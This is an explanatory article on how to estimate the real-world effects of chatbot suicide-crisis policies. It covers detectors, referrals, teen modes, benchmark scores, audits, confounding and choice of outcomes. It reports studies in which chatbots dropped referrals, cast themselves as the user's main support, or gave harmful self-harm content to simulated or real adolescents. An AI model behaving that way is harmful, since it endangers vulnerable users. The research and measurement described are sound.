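# Estimating the population effects of chatbot crisis policies: quasi-experiments and record linkage

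## What a chatbot crisis policy is, and how its effect differs from its score

A chatbot crisis policy is the set of rules and features that decide what a conversational AI system does when a user shows signs of suicide or self-harm risk. OpenAI has one for ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot that people bring their troubles to even though it was not built as a mental-health service. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), put the number of weekly users at about 800 million, so 0.15% is roughly 1.2 million people a week.

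Companies keep revising these policies under pressure from bereaved families' lawsuits and new state laws. They judge a revision mainly by rubric compliance, the share of the chatbot's replies to crisis conversations that clinicians or another AI model grade as meeting a written standard. This share doesn't measure whether the people who read the replies went on to call someone, hurt themselves or get better. Those outcomes are much harder to measure, and doing so takes methods from epidemiology and economics, and data that companies and health authorities hold.

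### The parts of a crisis policy

A chatbot crisis policy starts with an automated detector that marks conversations showing suicide or self-harm risk. A person whose conversation it marks is a flagged user. Because such conversations are rare, OpenAI accepts some false alarms in order to catch a useful share of the real cases. Among a million weekly users, 1,500 would show explicit signs of risk at OpenAI's rate of 0.15%. A hypothetical detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly marked 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and nearly 10,000 by mistake, so about 88% of flagged users would be false alarms. The later steps of the policy act on all flagged users, including those flagged by mistake.

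A crisis policy also covers the wording of the reply, which the developer shapes by training the model. On 27 October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians. The company had trained the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional care.

The app can also display contact details for a local hotline, which in the United States is 988, the national Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. OpenAI widened access to hotlines in the same round of changes.

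Routing means passing the conversation to a different model. Axios reported in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* that in September 2025 OpenAI was beginning to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI said these models apply safety guidelines more consistently.

Alerts bring in someone outside the chat. The September 2025 plan included notices to parents who had linked their account to their teenager's. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI began to offer a similar feature for adults, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The user names one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. If the automated system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user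 to start a conversation with the contact directly. A small team of trained reviewers then aims to review the case within an hour. If they also see a serious safety concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and asking them to check in, without chat details or a transcript. As of September 2025 OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy; Axios contrasted this with the human therapist's duty to report.

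The last part is a separate mode for an age group. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. According to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it automatically places users in this mode if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The estimate draws on the subjects a person discusses, the hours of use and the age of the account, and adults mistaken for minors can leave the mode by verifying their age, according to The Indian Express, in *Why ChatGPT is launching a teen version with stronger safeguards* (2026). Tighter limits on self-harm content apply by default. Parental controls apply only if parent and teenager both opt in, as The Korea Times reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). The mode reached free and paid personal accounts over several weeks, according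 to Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*.

OpenAI rarely changed one part at a time. Its October 2025 announcement covered the retrained model, the wider hotline access, the routing and new reminders to take breaks. ChatGPT for Teens launched with homework reminders, scheduled study hours and a ban on romantic language. Each of these is a bundled change, a policy change that a company releases together with others, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. If a teenager moves to another chatbot because ChatGPT will no longer write their essay, OpenAI also stops seeing that teenager's conversations in a crisis, for a reason unrelated to its suicide rules.

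### From a reply to an outcome

OpenAI's October 2025 model scored 91% compliant on the company's own test of hard self-harm and suicide conversations, compared with 77% for its predecessor. If that gain is real and carries over to everyday use, some of it may protect people directly, because the chatbot more reliably refuses to give instructions for self-harm. Much of the rest consists of better referrals, which help only if the person acts on them.

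If compliance rises from 80% to 90% among 10,000 flagged users, 1,000 more people get a reply that meets the standard (all the numbers in this example are invented). Of those, perhaps 950 carry on as they would have anyway, 20 call a helpline they would not otherwise have called, and 30 feel brushed off, close the app and tell nobody. If instead 30 called a helpline and 20 felt brushed off, compliance would still be 90%, and graders who see only the replies could not tell that the balance of good and harm had reversed.

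The most common outcome of a referral may well be that the person ignores it. Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental-health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline, even where the chatbot had repeatedly referred them to one. This is only weak evidence that referrals achieve nothing. The respondents were recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a non-profit. Most of them liked using chatbots, and only four described active suicidal thoughts at the time. The sample is also small, and if one referred person in twenty called, a random sample of 53 would still contain no callers about one time in fifteen. If one in twenty of 1.2 million people called, that would be 60,000 calls a week. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) argues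 that even marginal effects on individuals could be profound across a population, if as many people use chatbots for support as the highest estimates suggest. The same reasoning applies to marginal harms.

People who do reach a crisis service have better prospects, though the benefit is less certain than one might expect from the universal advice to call. Ajmani and colleagues cite research in which helplines reduced callers' immediate risk. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that young people who text a human crisis service are less distressed in the short term, but not enough evidence that they have fewer suicidal thoughts or acts.

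A referral can also push people away. One of the 53 respondents kept getting frustrated because the chatbot mostly repeated that they should call a helpline. They did not call, and went to sleep. But 60% of the respondents took a constructive step after their conversation, such as using a coping skill, seeking professional care or talking to a friend. We cannot tell from their accounts how many would have done so without the chatbot, or with one worded differently.

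### The dispute over firm redirection

Firm redirection is the policy of responding to signs of risk by pointing the user early and repeatedly to a helpline or other human help, rather than continuing the conversation on the user's terms.

Its supporters point to the limits of chatbots. The 16 clinicians and advocates whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed saw human contact as essential in a crisis. Zuromski and colleagues worry that a warm, validating chatbot may persuade a young person that they already have adequate help, delaying treatment. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) found some sign of this in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, where they played a scripted user who kept refusing help. The chatbots that gave up on referral soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. Nepal and colleagues also note that willingness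 to seek help tends to fall as symptoms get worse, a pattern psychologists call help negation. A chatbot that drops the subject at the first "no" is therefore most likely to drop it with the people in most danger.

The same pattern also supports the other side. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults who had used AI for emotional support. Respondents at higher risk had a weaker preference for resources or a human handoff over continued conversation. If the people at highest risk least want to be referred elsewhere, a chatbot that insists on it may end the only conversation they were willing to have.

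Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, build a legal argument on this. Jess Miers teaches law at the University of Akron, where Ray Yeh is a student. They hold that pushing 988 at the first mention of distress triggers shame in some people and frustrates others who already know the number and want something else. Fear of intervention without consent keeps some people from calling at all. They predict that laws attaching liability to any conversation later linked to harm will drive companies to give these blunt replies or end the conversation, and that users will move to places with less oversight. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* adds that most people who use chatbots for support are lonely, anxious or grieving but not in acute crisis, so a rule written for emergencies mostly affects people who are not in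 one. Miers and Yeh grant that crisis lines and traditional care are essential for some people, especially those in acute crisis.

The Techdirt point about who receives the rule is persuasive, especially given the arithmetic of false alarms. But the prediction that users will migrate is based on an analogy with social media, and neither article reports how many people went silent or went elsewhere after a chatbot redirected them. Both sides cite Question, Persuade, Refer, a programme that teaches laypeople to respond to someone who may be suicidal. Nepal and colleagues draw from it a duty to persuade, while Miers and Yeh emphasise the duty to build trust first.

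Ajmani and colleagues take a position in between. They would keep redirection as one strategy among several and add "bridge" conversations, in which the chatbot helps the user work out whom to contact, how, and what to say. The idea is attractive but as untested as the others. The disagreement is about how many redirected people reach human help who otherwise would not, how many stop disclosing, and how both numbers differ between people in danger and people flagged by mistake.

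### What would have happened otherwise

Each of those quantities compares what happened with something that did not happen. Suppose that, a year after launching Trusted Contact, OpenAI found fewer suicide attempts among users who had named a contact than among users who had not. (No such figures are public.) That difference alone would not show that the alerts prevented attempts.

A person who can name a trusted adult who agrees to take part already has something that protects against suicide, so the enrolled group might have done better than the rest even with the alert system switched off. This is called confounding, and it occurs when a difference in outcomes comes from something that varies with the policy rather than from the policy itself. Confounding can also make a useful feature look dangerous. If people mostly enrol after a bad scare, the enrolled group will have more suicide attempts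 than the rest.

To know the effect of Trusted Contact, we would have to compare what happened to enrolled users with what would have happened to the same people over the same year without it. Nobody can observe the second, which is called the counterfactual, so all designs for measuring effects use other people or other periods as a substitute.

A randomised trial creates the comparison group by chance. OpenAI could invite a random half of its adult users to name a contact and withhold the invitation from the other half for a year. With enough people, the two halves would start out alike, including in how many users were lonely or well supported, so a later difference too large to be chance would be due to the invitation. The comparison has to include everyone invited, whether or not they enrolled, because counting only those who chose to enrol would reintroduce confounding. Such a trial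 needs the company's consent, and many people would object to withholding a safety feature at random.

A quasi-experiment compares groups divided by a rule, date or rollout order that somebody set for other reasons, rather than by random assignment. If engineers had switched on Trusted Contact for some accounts in May and the others in July, based on account number, the July group could serve as the comparison group for the weeks in between. If they had started with the countries where they were most worried about suicide, the two groups would have differed from the outset and the comparison would be misleading. How persuasive a quasi-experiment is therefore depends on knowing why the groups were divided as they were, and usually only the company knows that.

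### Who has asked for outcome research

The fullest published agenda comes from Zuromski and colleagues at Crisis Text Line, an American service where people in crisis text with a human counsellor. Such a service stands to receive the referrals, which gives it an interest as well as expertise. They reviewed the literature in August 2026 and found no prospective research, which follows people forward in time, on how chatbot conversations affect young people's suicide risk, help-seeking or use of treatment.

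Their first two priorities are to learn from young people how they talk to chatbots when distressed, and to build tests and risk detection suited to that age group. The third is to study outcomes by following young chatbot users over time and measuring them often. In their example, adolescents with suicidal thoughts or behaviour, recruited for instance from a hospital ward, would answer brief surveys several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and whether they had turned to a parent, a therapist or a chatbot. The researchers would match the answers with the adolescents' chatbot conversations, which they could collect in two ways. They could give participants an interface run by the research team, which stores every conversation with its time but is not the app they normally use. Or they could ask participants to download transcripts from their own accounts and hand them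 over, which keeps the setting natural but requires more work from them. Samples should be large enough to show which young people chatbot use helps and which it harms.

Zuromski and colleagues' fourth priority is referrals. They want researchers to measure how often young users take up the help a chatbot recommends, using follow-up surveys and partnerships with crisis organisations that could record whether referred users make contact. They expect this to need the platforms' cooperation, because the companies keep the data on clicks. They would also test whether chatbots can talk users through obstacles to seeking help, and whether a "warm handoff", a live connection to a human counsellor, works better than a phone number.

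This programme would supply new facts, but following young users over time would not by itself show the effect of a crisis policy. Adolescents probably talk to chatbots more on their worst days, so heavy use and suicidal thoughts would rise together even if the chatbot had no effect. Such a study could help estimate a policy's effect if the policy changed partway through for some participants and not for others, but the agenda does not include that step.

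Nepal and colleagues call for experimental evidence of impact on help-seeking to settle what a chatbot should do after a refusal. Varadarajan and colleagues observe that no clinical evaluation of general-purpose chatbots has been shown to predict outcomes among high-risk users. After ChatGPT for Teens launched, child-safety experts quoted in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) said the company must prove it can be trusted before such products are given the benefit of the doubt. For teenage users, OpenAI has so far responded by adding more scores, from tests of its models against teen-specific standards, to the documents it publishes with each model.

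None of these authors names a quasi-experiment or proposes using record linkage, which matches records about the same person in separate databases, to join chat accounts to health or death records. Both methods are common in epidemiology, but a short search of PubMed and preprints found no one proposing either for chatbot crisis policies.

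## What simulated tests, surveys and company figures show

The evidence on chatbot crisis policies so far comes from simulated conversations, user surveys and figures companies release about their own products. None of it compares people exposed to a policy with similar people who were not, so it can't show how a policy affects people. But some of it is good evidence of how chatbots reply, and a study of outcomes has to start from what the chatbot did.

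### Scores from simulated conversations

In OpenAI's October 2025 figures, compliance rose from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5 to 91% for the new one. The test used more than 1,000 self-harm and suicide conversations, which the company chose because models were likely to fail on them. An automated grader checked the replies against OpenAI's written guide to good and bad responses. Everyday conversations are easier, and OpenAI cautions that these rates do not represent normal traffic.

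OpenAI gave only relative figures for normal traffic. It estimates that failing replies fell by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 65% to 80% across all the sensitive areas it measured, which include psychosis, mania and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Without the starting rate, outsiders can't turn this into a number of people. From a hypothetical starting rate of 10%, a 65% fall would improve the reply for 65 in every 1,000 flagged users, but from 1% it would improve it for only six or seven. OpenAI also uses the same guide to train the model and to grade it, so some of the gain may be the model learning to follow the guide, whether or not that helps users.

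OpenAI also asked clinicians to grade replies. They found 52% fewer undesired replies from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o in hard conversations about suicide and self-harm. Across the sensitive areas, the clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies. Two people guessing at random whether a reply was desirable would agree half the time, so this is modest agreement. The same clinicians graded both models, so it doesn't undo the difference between them, but a different panel might have applied a stricter or looser standard.

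A more detailed rubric seems to help. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked an open-source test called VERA-MH against human judgement. Language models played ten characters with different levels of suicide risk, some open about it and some guarded, in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five points, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the person to human care. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and agreement between their consensus and an AI judge using the same rubric was 0.81. The clinicians had mixed views on how realistic the simulated users were. The clinicians and researchers all worked for Spring Health, a mental-health company. The study is decent evidence that an AI judge can stand in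 for clinicians in applying this rubric.

On 31 August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that studies how AI models behave, published a much larger test. The test simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 artificial users and 77 variants of models released since May 2024. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how real people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, to make the artificial users more realistic. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they helped users connect with other people more often than older models did. But they would still help with creative writing when details suggested the story was about the user's own suicide.

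Transluce can present the same simulated user to two models and read both replies, so it can observe the counterfactual reply directly, which no study of real users can do. But simulation can't show what a person would do after the conversation, such as whether they would call a helpline.

Test results also depend on which part of the conversation the tester scores. In September 2026 Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The first reply included a referral to outside help in 99.7% of them, so a test of first replies would have found almost no difference between the chatbots. The scripted user then refused help up to ten times. One chatbot almost always stopped recommending help at the first refusal, while another was still recommending it after nearly all ten. In every pair of consecutive versions they tested, the newer one stopped sooner. This is compatible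 with Transluce's finding that newer models are safer, because the two teams measured different behaviours. It is unknown which behaviour matters more to a person in danger.

Results also depend on who the tester pretends to be. Zuromski and colleagues reviewed tests with simulated teenagers, in which most chatbots offered crisis resources. But when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm, it received harmful content 44% of the time.

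### The app and the model behind it

Many researchers test a model through its API, the interface that developers use to build the model into their own products. Ordinary users use the model in an app, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters and banners with crisis hotline numbers.

*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots' replies through the API with those in their consumer versions. In March 2026, the team, led from the research institute RAND, asked five chatbots 30 questions about suicide. They put each question to each chatbot 100 times through the API and 100 times through the consumer version, collecting 30,000 replies. The chatbots directly answered the question in 77.4% of replies through the API and 62.2% in the consumer version. For the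 questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous to answer, the figures were 24.8% and 4.6%. Gemini, however, answered slightly more often in its consumer version.

The gap on the most dangerous questions is more useful than the overall averages, which are harder to interpret because a direct answer is sometimes the right one. In one question, the user reports suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. A reply that urged the person to call a helpline counted as direct, while a refusal that pointed to a list of helplines counted as indirect.

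Transluce, which had special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare apps with APIs, found instead that models were not generally safer in the apps when banners were not counted. The results may differ because Cantor and colleagues sent single questions, many of them requests for information that a filter could catch, whereas Transluce's simulated users talked over many turns. Either way, a score from an API leaves out the banner, which is part of the crisis policy.

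### Did teenagers see fewer hotlines or more?

In October 2026 a public dispute arose over the difference between test replies and what users see. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) is an audit by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families. Its testers tried ChatGPT on accounts registered to teenagers in the five weeks before ChatGPT for Teens launched, then repeated the same prompts between 25 August and 28 September. Three child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* (Raj, 2026) and Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026) reported how the replies to those 201 prompts changed.

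| Share of replies that… | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred to a specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| gave any medical resource, including a hotline | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall in hotlines is probably not due to chance. Even if the testers ran each prompt only once in each period, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in forty. The three-point fall in medical resources of any kind could easily be due to chance.

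It is less clear whether the teen mode caused the fall. Common Sense Media calls the launch a natural experiment, but acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of the teen settings from that of any change OpenAI made to the underlying model during those weeks. Testing adult accounts before and after the launch would have helped, because a change in the model would probably have affected them too. The group tested accounts registered to 19-year-olds, but only after the launch. It also found that replies had become about half as long, which leaves less room for phone numbers.

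OpenAI disputed the audit. According to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning* (2026), the company said its aggregate data showed more hotline resources displayed to users under 18 over the same period. The article gives no numbers. The audit's findings and OpenAI's claim could both be true in at least three ways.

One possible explanation is that the app began to show the hotline number in a banner and the model stopped repeating it in the text. Testers who scored only the text would then record fewer hotline referrals, while OpenAI's display count went up.

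Another possible explanation is that Common Sense Media reported a share, whereas OpenAI may have reported a total. Suppose ChatGPT had 10,000 crisis conversations a week with users it knew to be under 18 and named a hotline in 33% of them, or 3,300. If the launch, the start of the school year and better age estimates doubled the conversations to 20,000, naming a hotline in 23% of them would make 4,600 (all these numbers except the two percentages are invented). More teenagers would see a hotline, even though each one in crisis was less likely to see one.

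The conversations may also have differed. The testers used a fixed set of prompts that psychiatrists considered serious. A more sensitive detector could raise OpenAI's count by showing hotlines to many teenagers who were merely sad, without reaching more of those whose messages resembled the test prompts.

OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the share of teenagers' crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared on screen in any form, before and after the launch. It would have to use the same detector in both periods, since a new one would change which conversations counted as crises.

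Researchers studying outcomes need to know whether the teen mode increased or reduced referrals. Suppose fewer teenagers called helplines after the launch. Researchers who assumed that the mode had increased referrals would conclude that referrals put teenagers off, but if the mode had in fact reduced referrals, the same drop in calls would suggest that referrals work. To interpret outcomes, researchers therefore need a record of what each user received, including the policy version, the text and any banner.

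Parental alerts raise the same problem. The testers opened more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after accounts are linked, and that most of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had passed the three-hour mark. It believes that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious any one of them is. Four alerts did arrive during its longer tests, on accounts that had sent hundreds of prompts. That fits its theory, but it would also fit a system that catches a small fraction of cases at random. A study that treated families as protected from the moment they linked accounts would count protection as starting about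 three hours too early if OpenAI is right, and perhaps weeks too early if Common Sense Media is right.

Both sides have interests. The Los Angeles Times, in *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), noted that Common Sense Media sponsored a new California law on chatbot safety for children, and that the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute behind the audit.

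Common Sense Media counts the missing hotline referrals as a failure, but it is also unclear whether teenagers are worse off when chatbots suggest hotlines less often and trusted adults more often. A 14-year-old who ignores a phone number might talk to an aunt, while a teenager whose parents are the problem might need the number. We can't estimate from the audit how many teenagers are in each group.

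### What users remember

Ajmani and colleagues asked people what they did after the conversation, which simulated tests cannot measure. Of the respondents, 60% took a constructive step: 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Another 16% went to sleep.

Nobody called a helpline, but this may have more to do with the respondents than with the referrals. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three said they would often or always be likely to use one. A third had turned to a chatbot because they feared being judged by other people, and a quarter because they did not want to burden anyone. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that referrals from chatbots do not lead such users to helplines and can make their distress worse. Earlier research they cite similarly found that few people follow up a helpline suggested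 by a search engine. The evidence that referrals worsen distress is a handful of accounts of frustration.

The study also relies on respondents' recall of their single most memorable conversation. To protect privacy, the researchers did not ask for transcripts, so we can't know how the chatbot worded its referrals. They collected the accounts in May and June 2025, before OpenAI's October update, so the accounts describe conversations under an older crisis policy. A survey also cannot include anyone who died.

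The researchers' interviews with six clinicians and ten advocates also produced ideas about what a good reply would contain. One advocate suggested that the chatbot ask whether the user has a person or place to go to the next day. This opinion is informed by work with people in crisis, but researchers would have to test it in a chatbot.

Larger surveys have focused on harm. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that includes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, more than 60% of whom had used conversational chatbots. In that survey, 47.1% reported at least one harm from a chatbot, 14.7% reported that one had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% reported that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported more of these harms than older ones.

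These figures are hard to reconcile with Transluce's finding that recent models almost never endorse suicide. The adolescents may have been using older models or companion apps, which act as a friend or partner. They may have seen encouragement in replies that a clinician would consider acceptable, or the simulations may miss what happens in long, personal conversations. Researchers would need the transcripts to choose between these explanations.

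Reports of bad replies, even if accurate, would not show whether the replies changed what the adolescents did. A link between heavy use and distress does not show this either. Nagata and colleagues describe a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health afterwards.

### Before and after without a comparison group

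Surveying the same people twice can show whether they changed, but not what caused the change. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week study of 1,284 new users of Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a scale of 0 to 10, sleep quality rose from 4.38 to 5.02 on a similar scale, and users left home slightly more often. None of the questions concerned suicide. Three of the four researchers list an affiliation with Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash.

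People tend to install a mental-health app when they feel worse than usual, and many would feel better a month later regardless. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It can be large enough to account for a result like this one. In the Ash data, first scores explain 28% of the variation in later life satisfaction, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. Suppose that the people who might install Ash average 6 out of 10 in ordinary times (an invented figure), and that those who did install it did so because they had dropped to 4.96. With no help from anyone, their expected score four weeks later is

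6 + 0.53 × (4.96 − 6) ≈ 5.45

They actually reported 5.46. Nobody knows the true ordinary average, so Ash may well have helped, but the results could have been much the same even if Ash had not.

The sample was also selective because it included only people who filled in the questionnaire both times. They had used Ash on a median of 19 of the 28 days, and users who were disappointed with it had probably stopped opening it. People who used Ash on more days reported better functioning at four weeks, even after adjusting for their functioning at the start, but people who are improving may find it easier to keep up a routine.

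### What company figures count

OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users are at explicit risk is the best available guide to how many people a crisis policy reaches. Common Sense Media's audit put ChatGPT's claimed audience at more than a billion people a week by September 2026, so the same rate would now mean about 1.5 million people. But the estimate dates from October 2025, and OpenAI warned that it might change materially as its methods and users changed. False positives could also inflate it. If the detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would account for a third of the 0.15%, unless OpenAI corrected for them.

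The percentage would be a poor measure of success, because it would also fall if a policy frightened users out of telling ChatGPT they were in danger. A drop to 0.10% after a policy change might mean that fewer users were in danger, or that just as many were but had learned not to mention it.

OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use, published on the same day as the Common Sense Media audit, has a similar weakness. The Indian Express reported that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the teenage conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI cited this as a sign that its measures were working.

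But conversations often end without a reminder. If 45% of these conversations would have stopped within five minutes anyway (an invented figure), the reminder achieved very little. It may also appear rarely. Common Sense Media's testers saw it twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, according to Raj. OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect with a randomised trial.

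## Which effect to estimate, with which outcome, and how many people it takes

"Does the new crisis policy work?" is too vague a question for a study to answer. Researchers first have to fix the estimand, the exact effect they set out to measure: on whom, of what, compared with what, and over how long. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) writes the effect of replacing one chatbot policy with another as

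E[Y(π) − Y(π′)]

Here Y(π) is a person's outcome if the chatbot follows policy π, Y(π′) is the same person's outcome under policy π′, and E is the average over everyone in the study. The paper distinguishes this policy effect from a message effect, which is the effect of changing one reply while holding the conversation up to that point fixed. If a company rewrites its chatbot's first reply to a suicidal user, the policy effect also includes the resulting changes in what the user writes next and in every later reply.

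We can't tell from a policy's effect which part of the policy mattered. In the paper's main example, researchers study civility by telling a chatbot to be civil, but the instruction is not the same thing as civility. Similarly, telling a chatbot to refer people to helplines may also make its replies shorter or colder, so the effect of that instruction is not the effect of being referred.

### All users, flagged users or the whole country

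Take a company with 10 million users in a country of 60 million people, and suppose that its detector would flag 100,000 of them over a year. Without a new policy, hospitals would treat 2,000 of the flagged users for self-harm, 16,000 users in all and 96,000 people in the country. The new policy prevents 200 of these cases, all among flagged users. (I.e. a good policy, with invented numbers.)

If 200 fewer people are treated in hospital for self-harm, that is a 10% fall among flagged users, a 1.25% fall among all users offered the policy, and a fall of about 0.2% in the country as a whole.

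The effect on flagged users is closest to what a clinician would want to know. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect on everyone offered the policy, whether or not it acted on them. Unlike the effect on flagged users, it includes harm to people the detector never flags, such as a user who hears that the chatbot alerts relatives and stops mentioning suicide.

Lawmakers need to know a policy's effect on the whole population, including people who have never used a chatbot. A policy can affect people outside the group it was meant for, which is called spillover. If a new referral message sent tens of thousands of extra callers a week to a helpline that had not hired more staff, other callers would wait longer. A company that compared users who got the message with users who didn't would miss this delay, because callers from both groups would be in the same queue.

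### People flagged after the change

Comparing users flagged before a policy change with those flagged after it is an unreliable way to estimate the policy's effect if the company changed its detector at the same time.

Suppose the old detector flagged 1,000 people a month, of whom 100 later needed hospital treatment for self-harm. A new, more sensitive detector flags the same kind of people plus 2,000 with milder signs, of whom 40 later need treatment. The rate among flagged users drops from 10% to 4.7% (140 out of 3,000) even though nobody has been helped, and the company could report this as halving self-harm.

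Researchers can fix this by running one version of the detector over the stored conversations from both periods. In the example, the old detector would flag about 1,000 people and find 100 cases in each month. OpenAI's published percentages can't be used for this comparison, since its detector may have changed between them.

Freezing the detector is not enough if the policy changes the text being scored. If the detector scores the whole conversation, a chatbot that mentions suicide more often may trigger it more often, so it should score only the user's words. But the chatbot's replies also affect what users write. Users may stop writing if they feel brushed off, or write much more if they feel heard. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting people from their first flag, before the new reply can affect what they write.

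A stricter option is to study only people whom the frozen detector flagged in the months before the change, and to follow both those who then got the new policy and those who did not. The policy can't have influenced who is in this group, but the results don't cover people whose first crisis came later.

### Writing the study down as a trial

Epidemiologists use a method called target trial emulation to avoid such mistakes. They write the protocol of the randomised trial they would run if they could, then state how they will use existing data to approximate each part of it. For a hypothetical company that adds a button connecting flagged users to a human counsellor, the protocol might look like this.

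| | The trial | The study of existing data |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Adults at their first flag from the frozen detector | The same, found in stored conversations |
| Policies compared | The usual reply with the button, or without it | The same two versions, confirmed from release logs |
| Who gets which | A coin toss for each account | Rollout order, if engineers set it by account number |
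| Start of the clock | The first flag | The first flag, in both groups |
| Outcome | Hospital-treated self-harm within six months | The same, from hospital records |
| Effect | Everyone assigned the button against everyone assigned no button | The same, by the version switched on for each account |

Mistakes about when follow-up starts cause some of the worst errors. Suppose the company instead compared people who pressed the button at any time in the six months with people who never did. A user who ended up in hospital on day 3 had only three days to press it, while a user who stayed well had 180. Pressers would therefore look safer even if the button did nothing. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because someone who first presses on day 50 must have stayed out of hospital for the first 49 days.

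Writing the protocol also shows which questions the data can't answer. If the company gave everyone the button on the same day, the row on who gets which treatment has to stay blank, and statistical adjustment can't fill it.

### From a click to a death

The available outcomes are, in order, clicks on a hotline number, contact with the helpline, emergency department visits, hospital treatment for self-harm, and death by suicide. Each successive outcome is closer to the policy's purpose, but most are also rarer than the one before and harder to get data on.

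A company can count clicks on a helpline link within hours, but a click is weak evidence that someone got help, because people can click out of curiosity and hang up, or dial from memory without clicking. Contact with a helpline is a better outcome to measure, and still common enough to study quickly. If 5% of flagged users called under the old policy and 6% under the new one (both figures are invented), a trial with about 17,000 flagged users would probably detect the difference. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, ChatGPT has that many flagged users in less than a day.

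*Crisis Outreach, Treatment Engagement, and Outcomes after Suicide Risk Screenings* (Graupensperger, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 42% of people referred to further services by traditional crisis lines follow through. A policy that doubled calls might therefore have a much smaller effect on treatment, and a smaller one still on self-harm.

Death is the outcome everybody cares about, and an increase is clearly bad. But deaths are rare, and final American figures usually appear 11 months after the year ends. Hospital-treated self-harm (an injury treated in an emergency department or on a ward) is more than ten times as common and serious enough to matter in itself.

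Emergency visits are hard to interpret as an outcome because a good policy may raise them. Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues report in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* that 9% of American high school students said in 2023 that they had attempted suicide in the past year, but only 2% had an injury from an attempt that a doctor or nurse treated. So more than three in four of those who reported an attempt had no such treatment.

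In a hypothetical population, 22% of 1,000 suicide attempts lead to an emergency department visit, which makes 220 visits. Under a new policy, a chatbot persuades some people not to attempt suicide and urges those who have made an attempt to get medical help. Attempts fall to 900, the share leading to a visit rises to 27%, and visits rise to 243 (all these numbers are invented except the 22%). A researcher who had only the hospital's count would conclude that the policy had increased suicide attempts by about 10%.

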